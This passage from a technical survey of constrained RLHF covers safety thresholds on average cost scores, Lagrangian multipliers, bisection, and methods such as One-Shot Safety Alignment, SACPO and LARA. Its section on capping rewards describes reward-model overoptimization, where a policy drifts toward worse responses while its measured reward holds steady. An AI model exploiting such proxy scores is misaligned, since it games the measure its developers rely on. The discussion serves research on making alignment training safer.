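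In the main experiment, the researchers compared SITAlign with a decoding method that maximizes a weighted combination of the scores. GPT-4 judged whether each method's responses at least matched a baseline's. SITAlign's rate for helpfulness was 22.3 percent better while it met its harmlessness threshold, and about 10 percent better when the secondary goal was humor. The weighted method did better on the secondary goals. One would expect this pattern from methods that balance the same goals differently, so the result shows that thresholds allow more helpfulness, but not that SITAlign is better overall. When the researchers raised the threshold, helpfulness fell, while the secondary score improved slightly and then leveled off.

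The idea seems strongest for goals such as humor or brevity, where people really do stop caring beyond some point.

### Constraint functions other than harm

The same form can bound many other properties. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) states it generally as one primary objective with a minimum for every other preference. Besides political and gender bias, Wachi and colleagues suggest verbosity and lack of diversity as targets. Written so that a higher g is always better, typical choices are:

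| Aim | g(x,y) | Example of a bound |
|---|---|---|
| Less bias | −(bias score of y) | b = −0.1: average bias score at most 0.1 |
| Shorter responses | −(number of tokens in y) | b = −300: at most 300 tokens on average |
| Fewer refusals of harmless prompts | −1 if y is a refusal, otherwise 0 | b = −0.05: refuse at most 5% |
| More refusals of harmful prompts | 1 if y is a refusal, otherwise 0 | b = 0.95: refuse at least 95% |
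| More varied responses | −log π(y\|x) | b = 2: entropy of at least 2 |

For the refusal rows, the developer has to sort prompts into harmless and harmful and take each average over only one group. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) uses both kinds of bound at once and applies them to each prompt instead of to an average. The probability of a refusal must be at least one set level on every unsafe prompt and at most another on every safe prompt. Within those limits, training keeps the model as close as possible to one that is helpful but unsafe, instead of maximizing a helpfulness or safety score.

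Hounie and colleagues also reverse the usual roles of length and quality. They trained a model for ranking search passages to favor short ones, on condition that the relevant passage outscores each irrelevant one by a set margin. Its ranking scored 183 on a length-weighted measure, compared with 203 for a model trained only for relevance. Relevance was nearly the same, at 0.73 rather than 0.74 on a scale where 1 means the relevant passage always comes first.

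Diversity differs from the other aims because its constraint function depends on the policy. Entropy, the usual measure of how varied a policy's responses are, is the average of −log π(y|x). Wachi and colleagues give g = −π(y|x) log π(y|x) and state that its average is the entropy. That formula has one factor of π too many, since averaging over sampled responses already weights each response by its probability. Entropy rises from 0.69 with two equally likely responses to 1.39 with four, but the average of the published formula is 0.35 in both cases. With eight, that average falls to 0.26, so requiring a minimum value for it could make responses less varied.

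Even with the correct formula, a response's g score falls as the policy gives it more probability, so a developer can't learn g once from annotators. Results that assume a fixed g don't carry over unchanged. This constraint is still manageable because it acts much like a second KL penalty that pulls the policy toward giving all responses equal probability.

### Capping a reward before it misleads

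Bounding a score can also protect against errors in that score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied overoptimization with a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. If developers know the reward level at which true quality starts to fall, they can train the model to reach that level and no higher.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-2, a small early language model, on everyday dialogue. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used an average of other text-quality metrics in place of human evaluation. As training raised either reward, this average first rose and then fell, and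 they called the turning point a "proxy point". Because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of reward levels differed from the turning points found by training on each reward alone.

The researchers then compared several ways of using those levels. The two best methods maximized closeness to the original model and constrained both rewards, one with floors and the other with exact targets. Exact targets did slightly better, probably because a floor allows a reward to keep rising past its proxy point. Maximizing the rewards under ceilings did worse, which they attribute to unstable training. Setting the targets 10 percent too low made the evaluation score level off early, and setting them 10 percent too high brought overoptimization back.

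A later test with larger models was less favorable. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained Alpaca-7B against reward models with up to 2.7 billion parameters and used a larger reward model as the standard of true quality. The constrained method held the smaller model's reward near its cap, but true quality kept changing and training was unstable. This is possibly because the smaller reward models matched the larger one's preferences about 76 percent of the time on responses that resembled their training data, but only 58 percent of the time on others. A policy can therefore drift toward worse responses while its measured reward stays the same. The team was promoting a rival method, which discourages responses unlike the training data and achieved the highest true quality in its tests, but the problem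 it identified applies to any bound on a learned score.

### How to choose

A goal is a good candidate for the constraint if the developer can say how much of it is enough. Length and refusal rates have natural units, and safe/unsafe labels let zero on a harmlessness score mark the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. For helpfulness, "no worse than the current model" is usually the clearest floor. If no level of a goal seems sufficient, it makes more sense to maximize it.

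Training pushes a maximized score as high as it can, so measurement errors at the top of the scale do the most damage. It pushes a constrained score only to the threshold b, so accuracy near b matters most. For example, a cost model that penalizes words like "murder" would be a poor measure of safety to maximize, because the policy would keep avoiding such words until it reached its helpfulness floor. If safety were the constraint instead, training would push the policy to avoid them only until its safety score reached b.

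Some bounds are also easier to verify than others. When Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge the same responses, over-refusal rates were highly stable across the judges, but harmful compliance rates varied substantially. A developer can therefore be more confident that a model meets a bound on over-refusal than one on harmful compliance.

The last consideration is which shortfall would be worse, since the maximized goal is the one that falls short when conditions deteriorate. For a public chatbot that might receive requests for weapon instructions, one harmful answer can matter more than many needless refusals, which favors a safety floor. For a tool whose vetted users ask alarming but legitimate questions, such as a reference system for toxicologists, refusals may be the worse error. A developer who can't accept either shortfall can set floors for both goals and keep the policy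 close to the reference policy, as Moskovitz and colleagues did with their two rewards. But two floors that can each be met alone may be impossible to meet together, in which case the developer must lower one.

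## What a bound on the average score requires

After choosing a goal to constrain, a developer still has to set a numerical threshold. How strict that threshold is depends on which prompts go into the average, how the model samples its responses and what units the score has. An average score of at most −3 can be hard to meet, impossible to meet or no constraint at all.

### Averaging over prompts and responses

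Written out in full, the average in the constraint is:

E[g(x,y)] = Σₓ D(x) · Σ_y π(y|x) · g(x,y)

D(x) is the probability that prompt x comes up. The inner sum averages over the responses the policy might give to one prompt, and the outer sum averages over prompts. Suppose three prompts in four are ordinary questions, whose answers always score 2, and the fourth is risky. Half the time the policy refuses the risky prompt, which scores 4, and half the time it gives a harmful answer, which scores −6. The risky prompt then averages −1, and the overall average is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−1) = 1.25. If training raises the refusal probability to 80 percent without changing the score of any response, the risky prompt's average and the overall average both rise to 2.

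The bound applies to responses from the policy in training, so the average over a fixed dataset doesn't show whether the policy meets it. The developer has to keep sampling new responses or reweight old ones, and either way the result is an estimate. If 20 of 1,000 sampled responses are harmful, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1.1 and 2.9 percent.

The average also depends on sampling settings such as temperature. A higher temperature makes a model's choice of tokens more random. Dai and colleagues sampled responses at a temperature of 1.2 during training, but plotted the costs of their finished models using greedy search, which always takes the most probable token. These are in effect two different policies, and one can meet a bound that the other violates.

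### Harm rates and average scores

The bound is easiest to interpret when the cost is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. The average cost is then the probability of a harmful response, so d = 0.02 allows at most 2 percent of responses to be harmful. In terms of g, harmful responses score −1, others score 0, and b = −0.02.

A learned cost has no such interpretation, because it can take any value on either side of zero. The following three policies show what can happen under a ceiling of −3, if a positive cost means harm:

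| Costs of the policy's responses | Average cost | Meets d = −3? | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always −3 | −3 | yes | 0% |
| Half −10, half 4 | −3 | yes | 50% |
| Always −2 | −2 | no | 0% |

The second policy meets the constraint because its very safe responses offset its harmful ones, while the third violates it without producing any harmful responses. A ceiling on the average of an unbounded score therefore doesn't limit the harm rate.

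Dai and colleagues introduced their threshold to control "the probability of generating harmful responses", but it does so only indirectly. As the average cost fell over their three rounds of training, the share of responses to their evaluation prompts that annotators judged harmful also fell, from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent. Nobody could have calculated the final share from the threshold of −3, so annotators had to measure it.

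The logistic function converts a single response's score into the probability that an annotator would call the response unsafe, so a score of −3 means a chance of about 5 percent. A threshold of −3 on the average score does not keep the average probability at 5 percent. The policy that splits its responses evenly between −10 and 4 has an average score of −3, but its average σ(c) is 0.49.

A developer who wants a bound in units of probability could constrain the average of σ(c) instead of the average of c. But σ(c) barely changes between c = 10 and c = 5, so training would only weakly favor a somewhat less harmful response over a very harmful one. Training on the raw score and measuring the harm rate separately avoids this problem.

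### What a nonnegative cost guarantees

If the cost can't be negative, a bound on its average does limit how often high costs occur. Take any level t above zero. Responses that cost at least t contribute at least t each to the average, and the others contribute at least 0, so E[c] ≥ t · P(c ≥ t). Rearranging this and using E[c] ≤ d gives Markov's inequality:

P(c ≥ t) ≤ d/t

For example, suppose annotators grade harm from 0 to 3 and the average grade may be at most 0.06. Then at most 2 percent of responses can have grade 3, at most 3 percent can have grade 2 or higher, and at most 6 percent can have grade 1 or higher. None of these limits can be lowered without further information. For instance, a policy whose responses have grade 3 in 2 percent of cases and grade 0 otherwise has an average of exactly 0.06.

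Using a bound on the average score to guarantee that severe harms are rare also restricts mild harms. To keep grade-3 responses below 1 in 1,000, the developer must set d = 0.003, which also limits the mildest harms to 3 in 1,000. That could cause many needless refusals.

The same reasoning works for a cost that can be negative but has a known minimum, because adding a constant makes it nonnegative. Costs in Dai and colleagues' first round went down to about −20. If −20 were the true minimum, c + 20 would be nonnegative, and a ceiling of −3 on the average cost would limit the average of c + 20 to 17. The share of responses with a cost of zero or more would then be at most 17/20, or 85 percent, which is far too weak a guarantee to be useful.

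### The mix of prompts

Even a true harm rate depends on what fraction of the prompts are risky. Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 20 percent of risky prompts and to no others. The same model's harm rate is 2 percent (0.1 × 20) if a tenth of the prompts are risky and 10 percent if half are.

| Share of risky prompts | This model's harm rate | Harm rate on risky prompts that d = 0.02 permits |
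|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 100% |
| 10% | 2% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 4% |

In the first row, a model could respond harmfully to every risky prompt and still meet the bound. A threshold therefore means little unless the developer also states the prompt mix. Whatever the mix, a user who sends only risky prompts to the example model gets a harmful response 20 percent of the time.

With a learned score, responses to ordinary prompts also affect the average. If they score −10 on average and responses to risky prompts score 5, the overall average is −8.5 when a tenth of prompts are risky and −2.5 when half are. Only the first average meets a ceiling of −3.

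The mix of prompts used in training usually differs from the mix in real use, often on purpose. Dai and colleagues adjusted their mix at the start of every round, using prompts unrelated to safety, risky prompts the model already handled well, risky prompts it didn't, and attacks written by researchers. Their ceiling was −3 in both the second and third rounds, but it applied to a different set of prompts and a different cost model in each.

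Chittepu and colleagues set their multiplier, λ, using 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each, and warn that it may be wrong if users send different prompts. They suggest resampling the 2,000 prompts many times, calculating λ for each resample and using one of the higher values. This allows for chance variation among the prompts, but not for kinds of prompt that the set lacks.

A more direct remedy is to report safety on risky prompts separately. Wachi and colleagues tested harmlessness on 83 prompts designed to provoke unsafe responses and helpfulness on 129 harmless ones, partly because most prompts in real use are harmless. A developer who knows the harm rate on risky prompts can multiply it by the share of prompts they expect to be risky. The result still depends on which risky prompts were tested, since some are much harder to handle safely than others.

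### Why an absolute threshold needs an anchor

Annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so their comparisons don't determine where zero falls on each prompt's score scale. The scores g(x,y) and g(x,y) + f(x) fit the comparisons equally well, where f(x) is any shift that depends only on the prompt. But a policy can meet a bound on its average score under one and fail it under the other. Suppose prompts A and B are equally common and a policy's average g is −1, which fails a minimum of 0. If another training run produces a score that is 4 higher for every response to A and unchanged for B, the policy's average rises by 2, to 1, and the policy passes.

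The shift changes every policy's average by the same amount, E[f(x)], because the policy does not affect which prompts come up. It therefore never changes which of two policies counts as safer, but it moves both averages relative to the threshold. If the prompt mix changes, E[f(x)] changes with it, so a threshold that works for one set of prompts may not work for another.

An absolute threshold therefore needs an anchor outside the comparisons, such as Safe RLHF's safe/unsafe labels or the behavior of an existing model.

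### Requiring an improvement over the reference policy

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, require the trained policy to be safer than the reference policy by a margin m:

E_π[g(x,y)] − E_ref[g(x,y)] ≥ m

Both averages use the same prompts, so the shift f(x) adds E[f(x)] to each and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, as in the remedy that Latham and Moharrami proposed. In the example with prompts A and B, suppose the reference policy averages −3 and the trained policy averages −1, an improvement of 2. After the shift, they average −1 and 1, so the improvement is still 2.

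Converting between the two kinds of threshold takes one addition or subtraction:

b = m + E_ref[g(x,y)]  and  m = b − E_ref[g(x,y)]

If the reference policy's average score is −1, requiring an improvement of m = 4 is the same as setting a floor of b = 3. In terms of cost, the negative of the score, the reference policy averages 1 and the ceiling is d = 1 − 4 = −3. For a given score, prompt mix and reference policy, the required improvement and the floor select the same policies. However, a shift in the score's unknown zero point changes how strict a fixed b is, while a fixed m still requires the same improvement.

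The relative form also allows training on comparisons without first building separate reward and safety models. Huang and colleagues developed a version of their method that does this, and they think this approach would not work with an absolute threshold.

The disadvantage is that an improvement over an unsafe model may not be enough. Dai and colleagues' starting model, Alpaca-7B, gave harmful responses to 53 percent of evaluation prompts, so a reduction of ten percentage points would still leave 43 percent. The baseline can also change, as it did in their second round of training, when the reference policy was the model produced by the first. If a developer requires a margin of 3 in each of three such rounds, with the same score and prompts, the final model must be at least 9 points safer than the original.

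Like an absolute threshold, a required margin of improvement in the average score doesn't determine a rate, such as how often annotators would prefer the new response. If every response's score improves by 3, annotators would prefer the new one on safety about 95 percent of the time. If half of the scores improve by 6 and the rest don't change, the average improvement is still 3, but that figure falls to about 75 percent.

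### Bounds that do nothing and bounds no policy can meet

The threshold b affects training only within a range. The lower end is G₀, the average safety of the policy that training would produce with no constraint. If b is at or below G₀, that policy already meets the bound, so the multiplier is 0 and the constraint has no effect.

At the upper end is the average a policy would reach by always giving the safest possible response to every prompt:

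G_max = Σₓ D(x) · max_y g(x,y)

No policy can meet a bound b above G_max. When b is between G₀ and G_max, the best policy has an average score of exactly b, because any extra safety would lower the training objective.

Theoretical work on constrained alignment usually assumes strict feasibility, also called the Slater condition, which requires some policy to score strictly above the threshold b. Huang and colleagues, Wachi and colleagues, and Chittepu and colleagues all make this assumption. It rules out b = G_max, and as b approaches G_max, the multiplier can grow without limit. A policy that refuses everything may have a harm rate of zero and so satisfy a limit of d = 0, but that limit isn't strictly feasible because no harm rate is below zero.

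Chittepu and colleagues tested several ceilings on average cost in an experiment on choosing among sampled responses. They used 20 responses per prompt from a small Llama model and calculated the λ that each ceiling required.

| Ceiling on average cost | Multiplier λ | Average cost of the chosen responses |
|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
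| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | infeasible |

Choosing by helpfulness alone already gave an average cost of −3.50, so ceilings of −2 and −3 had no effect. The ceiling affected the choice only within a range about one point wide. Near the end of that range, lowering the average cost by another 0.14 required a multiplier ten times as large. Someone who copied the ceiling of −3 from Safe RLHF would have reported that the method met its constraint, even though choosing by helpfulness alone would have met it too.

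The limit near −4.5 applies to picking among 20 responses from an unchanged model. Training can make safer responses more likely, so a trained policy might be able to meet −5. In principle, a policy can put all its probability on any response the reference policy could give, however rare.

Errors in the score also affect which thresholds are feasible. Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model gave a high cost to one refusal. If the cost model scores even the safest available response to many prompts as harmful, G_max falls, and a threshold that looks reasonable may be impossible to meet.

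Even a requirement to be no less safe than the reference policy can be demanding. Huang and colleagues calculated the multiplier for eight margins, starting from Alpaca-7B. Their loosest margin, −1.4, allows average safety to fall by 1.4, yet it still required a positive multiplier of 0.10. Training for helpfulness alone would therefore have reduced average safety by more than 1.4.

They then trained a model for each margin and measured its improvement on test prompts. The results were close to the targets, and for margins of 1.2 and 3.5 the whole 95 percent confidence interval was above the target. The three strictest margins were harder to meet. At 4.2 and 4.5 most of the interval was below the target, and at 5.4 all of it was, with a range of 5.00 to 5.39. So a policy that meets a bound may exist in theory even if training doesn't quite find it.

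### How researchers have chosen thresholds

Published thresholds seldom come with an argument that they are safe enough. Dai and colleagues list their ceilings in a table of training settings, without giving reasons there. Zero at least marks the border between safe and unsafe in their cost model, but −3 has no comparable meaning. Pandit and colleagues describe the threshold in Safe RLHF as "predefined". *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests a constrained method on a language model of only 70 million parameters, calls it "user-specified". Under either description, whoever runs the training chooses the threshold.

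Chittepu and colleagues explain that they set the ceiling at −4 for their Llama model because its average cost was already low before any safety training, and at 0.8 for a Qwen model because it needed a more permissive limit. This explanation and the range of ceilings they tried show that −4 is feasible and has an effect, but not that the responses are acceptably safe. By their description, the cost model learned only from comparisons, so neither −4 nor 0.8 has a known position relative to the border between safe and unsafe responses. Setting the limit by what each model can achieve also gives a less safe model a more lenient limit.

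Huang and colleagues don't explain how they chose their eight margins, which run from −1.4 to 5.4 at uneven intervals. Most of the corresponding multipliers are round numbers, such as 0.5, 0.75 and 2, so they may have chosen the multipliers first. Any wide range of margins would have let them check whether they could predict the improvement in safety, which was their purpose. Wachi and colleagues state their theory in terms of a threshold b, but in their experiments they vary the ratio β/λ and compare the resulting models.

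Of the thresholds in the studies described so far, SITAlign's harmlessness threshold of −12 has the clearest link to behavior, because its developers based it on GPT-4's judgements of which responses were harmless. But the constraint applies to an expected score, so it doesn't guarantee any particular share of harmless responses.

A developer could also choose the threshold based on a tolerable harm rate. The developer would set that rate for a stated set of risky prompts, train models at several thresholds, have people label a sample of each model's responses, and keep the loosest threshold whose model stays within the rate. This requires several training runs, and the developer would have to repeat the labeling whenever the cost model, the prompts or the sampling settings changed.

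## The best policy under the bound and how to compute it

For a given threshold b, the constrained problem has an exact solution. It multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that depends on the response's two scores, and its only unknown is the multiplier λ. A developer can estimate λ before training, using responses from the reference policy.

### Turning the bound into a price

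The usual first step in constrained optimization is to move the constraint into the objective, with λ ≥ 0 as its weight. The result is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[r(x,y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ · (E[g(x,y)] − b)

The last term gives a policy credit for averaging above b and charges it for averaging below b.

The dual function, D(λ), is the highest value of L that any policy reaches at a given λ. For a feasible policy, the last term is zero or positive, so L is at least as high as the original objective. D(λ) is therefore an upper limit on the original objective for any feasible policy, whatever λ is. The lowest of these limits is the most informative, and under a mild condition a feasible policy reaches it.

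### The best policy at a given λ

At a fixed λ, the term λb is the same for every policy, so maximizing L is ordinary RLHF with r + λg as the reward. Nothing links the prompts any more, and each one has its own solution:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x,y) + λg(x,y))/β) / Z_λ(x)

Z_λ(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x,y) + λg(x,y))/β)

Z_λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that no other policy does better, Chittepu and colleagues take logarithms, which turns the first line into r + λg = β · log(π_λ/π_ref) + β · log Z_λ. Substituting this into the objective for one prompt gives:

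E_π[r + λg] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z_λ(x) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_λ)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π_λ and positive otherwise, so π_λ is the only maximizer.

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability. If one has a combined score r + λg that is β higher than the other's, it is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely under π_λ. A small β therefore concentrates the policy on a few high-scoring responses.

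### Finding λ by bisection

Putting π_λ back into L leaves a function of one variable:

D(λ) = β · E[log Z_λ(x)] − λb

Here the average is over prompts only. Differentiating log Z_λ with respect to λ gives the average of g/β under π_λ, so β cancels and the slope is:

D′(λ) = E_{π_λ}[g(x,y)] − b

The slope of D is the average safety of π_λ minus the bound or, in terms of cost, the ceiling d minus the average cost. Differentiating again gives 1/β times the variance of g among π_λ's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. A variance is never negative, so D is convex, and neither its slope nor the policy's average safety falls as λ rises.

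If the slope at λ = 0 is zero or positive, the policy trained without a constraint meets the bound. D is then lowest at λ = 0, and the constraint doesn't change the best policy. Otherwise the slope is negative there, and the developer looks for the λ at which it reaches zero. Bisection does this by testing the midpoint of an interval. If the average of g at the midpoint is below b, λ is too small and the search continues in the upper half; if it is above b, the search continues in the lower half.

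The search succeeds if the bound is strictly feasible, meaning that some policy averages above b. As λ grows, π_λ concentrates on the safest responses and its average rises toward the highest possible value, which is above b because the bound is strictly feasible. The slope therefore crosses zero at some λ*. There π_λ* averages exactly b, the last term of the Lagrangian vanishes, and D(λ*) equals the original objective of π_λ*. Since no feasible policy's objective can exceed D(λ*), π_λ* solves the constrained problem. This equality between the best objective and the lowest upper limit is known as strong duality.

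Latham and Moharrami give a test for strict feasibility when the safety score is an estimate. They take the policy that always picks the response with the highest estimated safety, compute its average estimated safety, and subtract an allowance for estimation error. If the result is still above the floor, strict feasibility holds, provided the allowance covers the error. Huang and colleagues add that only one λ solves the problem if g varies among the responses to at least some prompts. If g never varied, every policy would have the same average safety.

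### A worked example

Suppose one prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference policy. A refusal has r = 0 and c = 0, a careful answer has r = 2 and c = 0.2, and a harmful answer has r = 3 and c = 1. Let β = 1.

Without a constraint, the three factors are exp(0) = 1, exp(2) = 7.39 and exp(3) = 20.09, which add up to 28.47. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.035, 0.259 and 0.705. The average cost is 0.259 × 0.2 + 0.705 × 1, or about 0.76.

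Now let the ceiling be d = 0.3. Since g = −c, the factors become exp(r − λc), and the policy changes with λ as follows:

| λ | Refusal | Careful answer | Harmful answer | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.035 | 0.259 | 0.705 | 0.757 | 2.635 |
| 2 | 0.115 | 0.571 | 0.313 | 0.428 | 2.083 |
| 2.99 | 0.165 | 0.669 | 0.166 | 0.300 | 1.837 |
| 4 | 0.213 | 0.708 | 0.078 | 0.220 | 1.652 |
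| 10 | 0.500 | 0.500 | under 0.001 | 0.100 | 1.001 |

At λ = 2.99 the factors are 1, exp(2 − 0.598) = 4.06 and exp(3 − 2.99) = 1.01, and they sum to 6.07. The average cost is 0.669 × 0.2 + 0.166 × 1 = 0.300, which meets the ceiling of 0.3 exactly. The policy still gives the harmful answer one time in six, because the ceiling limits only the average cost.

In the last row, the multiplier is too large. At λ = 10, the penalty for the careful answer's small cost is 2, which cancels its entire reward, so the policy refuses half the time.

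Bisection needs an upper end for its first interval. Wachi and colleagues show that if some policy satisfies the bound with margin ξ, then λ* is at most the difference between the best feasible objective and that policy's objective, divided by ξ. Always refusing satisfies the bound with margin 0.3. Its reward is 0 and its divergence from the reference is log 3, so its objective is −log 3, or about −1.10. The best feasible objective can't exceed the unconstrained maximum, 2.25. So λ* is at most (2.25 + 1.10)/0.3, or about 11.2, and ten halvings narrow the interval from 0 to 11.2 to a width of about 0.01.

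### What λ measures

The ceiling lowers the average reward from 2.635 to 1.837, a loss of 0.80. But the constrained policy stays closer to the reference policy, with a divergence of 0.23 instead of 0.38, so the full objective falls by less, from 2.25 to 1.60. The dual function gives the same value, log(6.07/3) + 2.99 × 0.3 = 1.60.

The multiplier λ is the rate at which the objective falls as the bound tightens, which *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* describes as the sensitivity of the objective to the threshold. Lowering the ceiling from 0.30 to 0.29 lowers the objective by about 2.99 × 0.01 = 0.03. Of this, 0.021 is lost reward and 0.009 is an increase in the KL penalty, so the common description of λ as the reward given up per unit of safety is accurate only if the KL penalty counts as part of the reward.

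The optimal λ rises as the bound tightens. It is 4 at a ceiling of 0.22 and about 10 at 0.10. At a ceiling of zero, no finite λ is enough, because only a policy that always refuses meets that ceiling. At a ceiling of 0.8, the optimal λ is zero. The slope at λ = 0 is 0.8 − 0.757, which is positive, so the unconstrained policy already complies.

### Estimating the sums from samples

The formula is exact, but Z_λ(x) is a sum over every response the model could write. Latham and Moharrami could compute it directly because their policy chose between two stored responses. They describe exact evaluation for unrestricted text as a substantial assumption.

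Developers instead estimate the sum by sampling K responses to each prompt from the reference policy and scoring them with both models. They replace Z_λ(x) with the average of exp((r + λg)/β) over the sample, and estimate π_λ's average safety by weighting each sampled response in proportion to exp((r + λg)/β). Because λ affects only the weights, they can reuse the same scored responses for every λ, and each step of the search requires only arithmetic.

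With too few responses per prompt, this estimate makes λ too large. Suppose the developer samples only two responses to each of many prompts like the one in the example. For one prompt in nine, both samples are the harmful answer, so reweighting can't lower that prompt's estimated cost. To bring the overall average down to 0.3, the search has to lower the estimated cost of the other prompts further, which gives a λ of about 3.8 instead of 2.99. The exact policy for λ = 3.8 has an average cost of about 0.23 and a reward of 1.68. It is safer than the developer required, but it gives up 0.16 of reward that the bound allowed.

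### One-Shot Safety Alignment

Huang and colleagues based a training method on this calculation in *One-Shot Safety Alignment*. They took 1,000 prompts from a Peking University safety dataset, sampled 128 responses to each from Alpaca-7B, and scored them with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. They then found λ by gradient descent on the dual function and trained the model once on r + λg. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues instead adjusted λ while the model trained.

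For the training step they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses without reinforcement learning. DPO uses the closed form in reverse. If π is the best policy for some score s, then:

s(x,y) = β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) cancels when we subtract the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on such differences, so it can use the policy's own probabilities in place of a reward model's scores. To create the preference pairs, Huang and colleagues scored two responses by r + λg and drew the winner at random with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula.

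The multiplier λ rose with the required margin, as expected. With β = 0.1, it was 0.75 for a margin of 2.8, 1.13 for 4.2, and 2 for 5.4. The trained models came close to most of their target margins, but the team measured safety with the same cost model they had used to find λ and to label the pairs. The match therefore confirms that the formula predicts the cost model's scores, but it is little evidence of how people would judge the responses.

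A more independent evaluation used GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's responses with Alpaca-7B's, with separate prompts for safety and helpfulness. At any given level of helpfulness, the one-shot models were the safest of those tested. The others included the first-round Safe RLHF model and models trained with DPO for safety or helpfulness alone.

A second version of the method works without reward and cost models. It first trains one model for helpfulness only and another for safety only, both with DPO on human comparisons. The logarithm of each model's probability relative to the reference policy then replaces r or g, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. This version did slightly worse in GPT-4 Turbo's judgments. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the substitute scores, which predicted annotators' preferences less accurately than the trained reward and cost models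 did.

They also tested how much data the search for λ needs. Using more than about 600 prompts made little difference. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the search overestimated λ, particularly for strict margins, the same error as in the two-sample example. A developer with a limited budget should therefore collect more responses per prompt before adding prompts.

Training took about 15 hours per model on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card. Huang and colleagues compare this with the 20 hours per run that Moskovitz and colleagues reported for constrained training on a faster card. They estimate 40 to 60 hours for Safe RLHF, though Dai and colleagues did not report a time. These comparisons are rough because the models, data and algorithms differed. A developer who changes the bound can recalculate λ from the stored scores but still has to train the model again.

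### Aligning in two steps

Wachi and colleagues use the same formula to split the training in two. Their method, Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Policy Optimization (SACPO), relies on the fact that the exponential of a sum is a product:

exp((r + λg)/β) = exp(r/β) · exp(λg/β)

Multiplying the reference policy by the first factor and rescaling gives π_r, the best policy for reward alone. Multiplying π_r by the second factor and rescaling again gives the constrained solution. The second step is an ordinary alignment problem, with g as the reward, π_r as the reference policy and a KL penalty of strength β/λ.

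In the three-response example, the reward step gives probabilities of 0.035, 0.259 and 0.705. The safety step multiplies them by exp(−2.99c), which is 1 for the refusal, 0.55 for the careful answer and 0.05 for the harmful one. After rescaling, the result is 0.165, 0.669 and 0.166, as before. Applying the safety step first gives 0.625, 0.344 and 0.031, and applying the reward factors then gives the same final policy, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. This works only for the KL penalty, since other measures of drift don't produce exponential factors.

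The two steps can use different data and algorithms. Wachi and colleagues combined DPO with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which only needs each response to be labeled desirable or undesirable. They trained Alpaca-7B on more than 30,000 expert comparisons and had GPT-4 judge its responses against those of the original model.

Training for helpfulness with either algorithm and then for safety with DPO greatly improved harmlessness and slightly reduced helpfulness. GPT-4 rated the resulting models as more helpful and more harmless than Safe RLHF's, although the later Safe RLHF models had had further rounds of data collection and training. Using KTO for the safety step gave much worse results. The team guessed that KTO doesn't suit safety training but didn't establish why.

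Reversing the order usually made little difference, as the theory predicts. The clearest exception was at a ratio β/λ of 0.01, where the safety-first model performed poorly. Wachi and colleagues also used this setting for their most conservative safety training. They suggest that the network couldn't represent the required policy well enough, or that DPO didn't reach its optimum, but they leave the question open. Either cause would invalidate the argument, because the second step builds on the policy the first step actually produced.

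SACPO doesn't include a way to find λ, so the developer trains models at several ratios and compares them. To save training runs, Wachi and colleagues tried averaging the weights of a network trained only for helpfulness with those of a copy retrained for safety using a deliberately large multiplier, λ̄. They tested mixes with 25, 50 and 75 percent of the safer network. These merged models did better than averages of a helpfulness-only network and a safety-only one.

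The closed form helps explain why such a mixture can work. If the two policies were exactly optimal, averaging their log-probabilities, with a share q for the safer one, would give the best policy for a multiplier of qλ̄. Averaging the networks' weights approximates this only to the extent that small changes in the weights change the log-probabilities proportionally, so a developer would have to measure whether a merged model meets the bound.

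A later comparison was less favorable to SACPO. Pandit and colleagues compared it with their own fixed-penalty method on 1,172 prompts and found that SACPO accumulated 20.4 percent more regret, a measure of lost performance. They counted 922 of its responses (79 percent) as safe, and 783 of those as also helpful. But they scored safety with their own cost model and calculated regret with the penalty of 20 that they had used to train their own model. Those choices favor their method, so the result is weak evidence about the two-step approach.

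### Reranking an unchanged model

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), which Chittepu and colleagues introduced in July 2026, uses the formula without training the language model. It finds λ by bisection on stored samples, as in One-Shot Safety Alignment. When a user sends a prompt, the model writes several responses, and the system returns the one with the highest r − λc, a selection method called best-of-N.

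Choosing the top response out of N candidates (best-of-N) differs from sampling from π_λ. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that, under assumptions about how the data arise, best-of-N behaves much like the best policy whose KL divergence from the reference is log N, which is about 3.0 for 20 candidates. N therefore determines how far the system moves from the reference policy, as β does in the formula, so a λ calculated for one β may not suit a given N.

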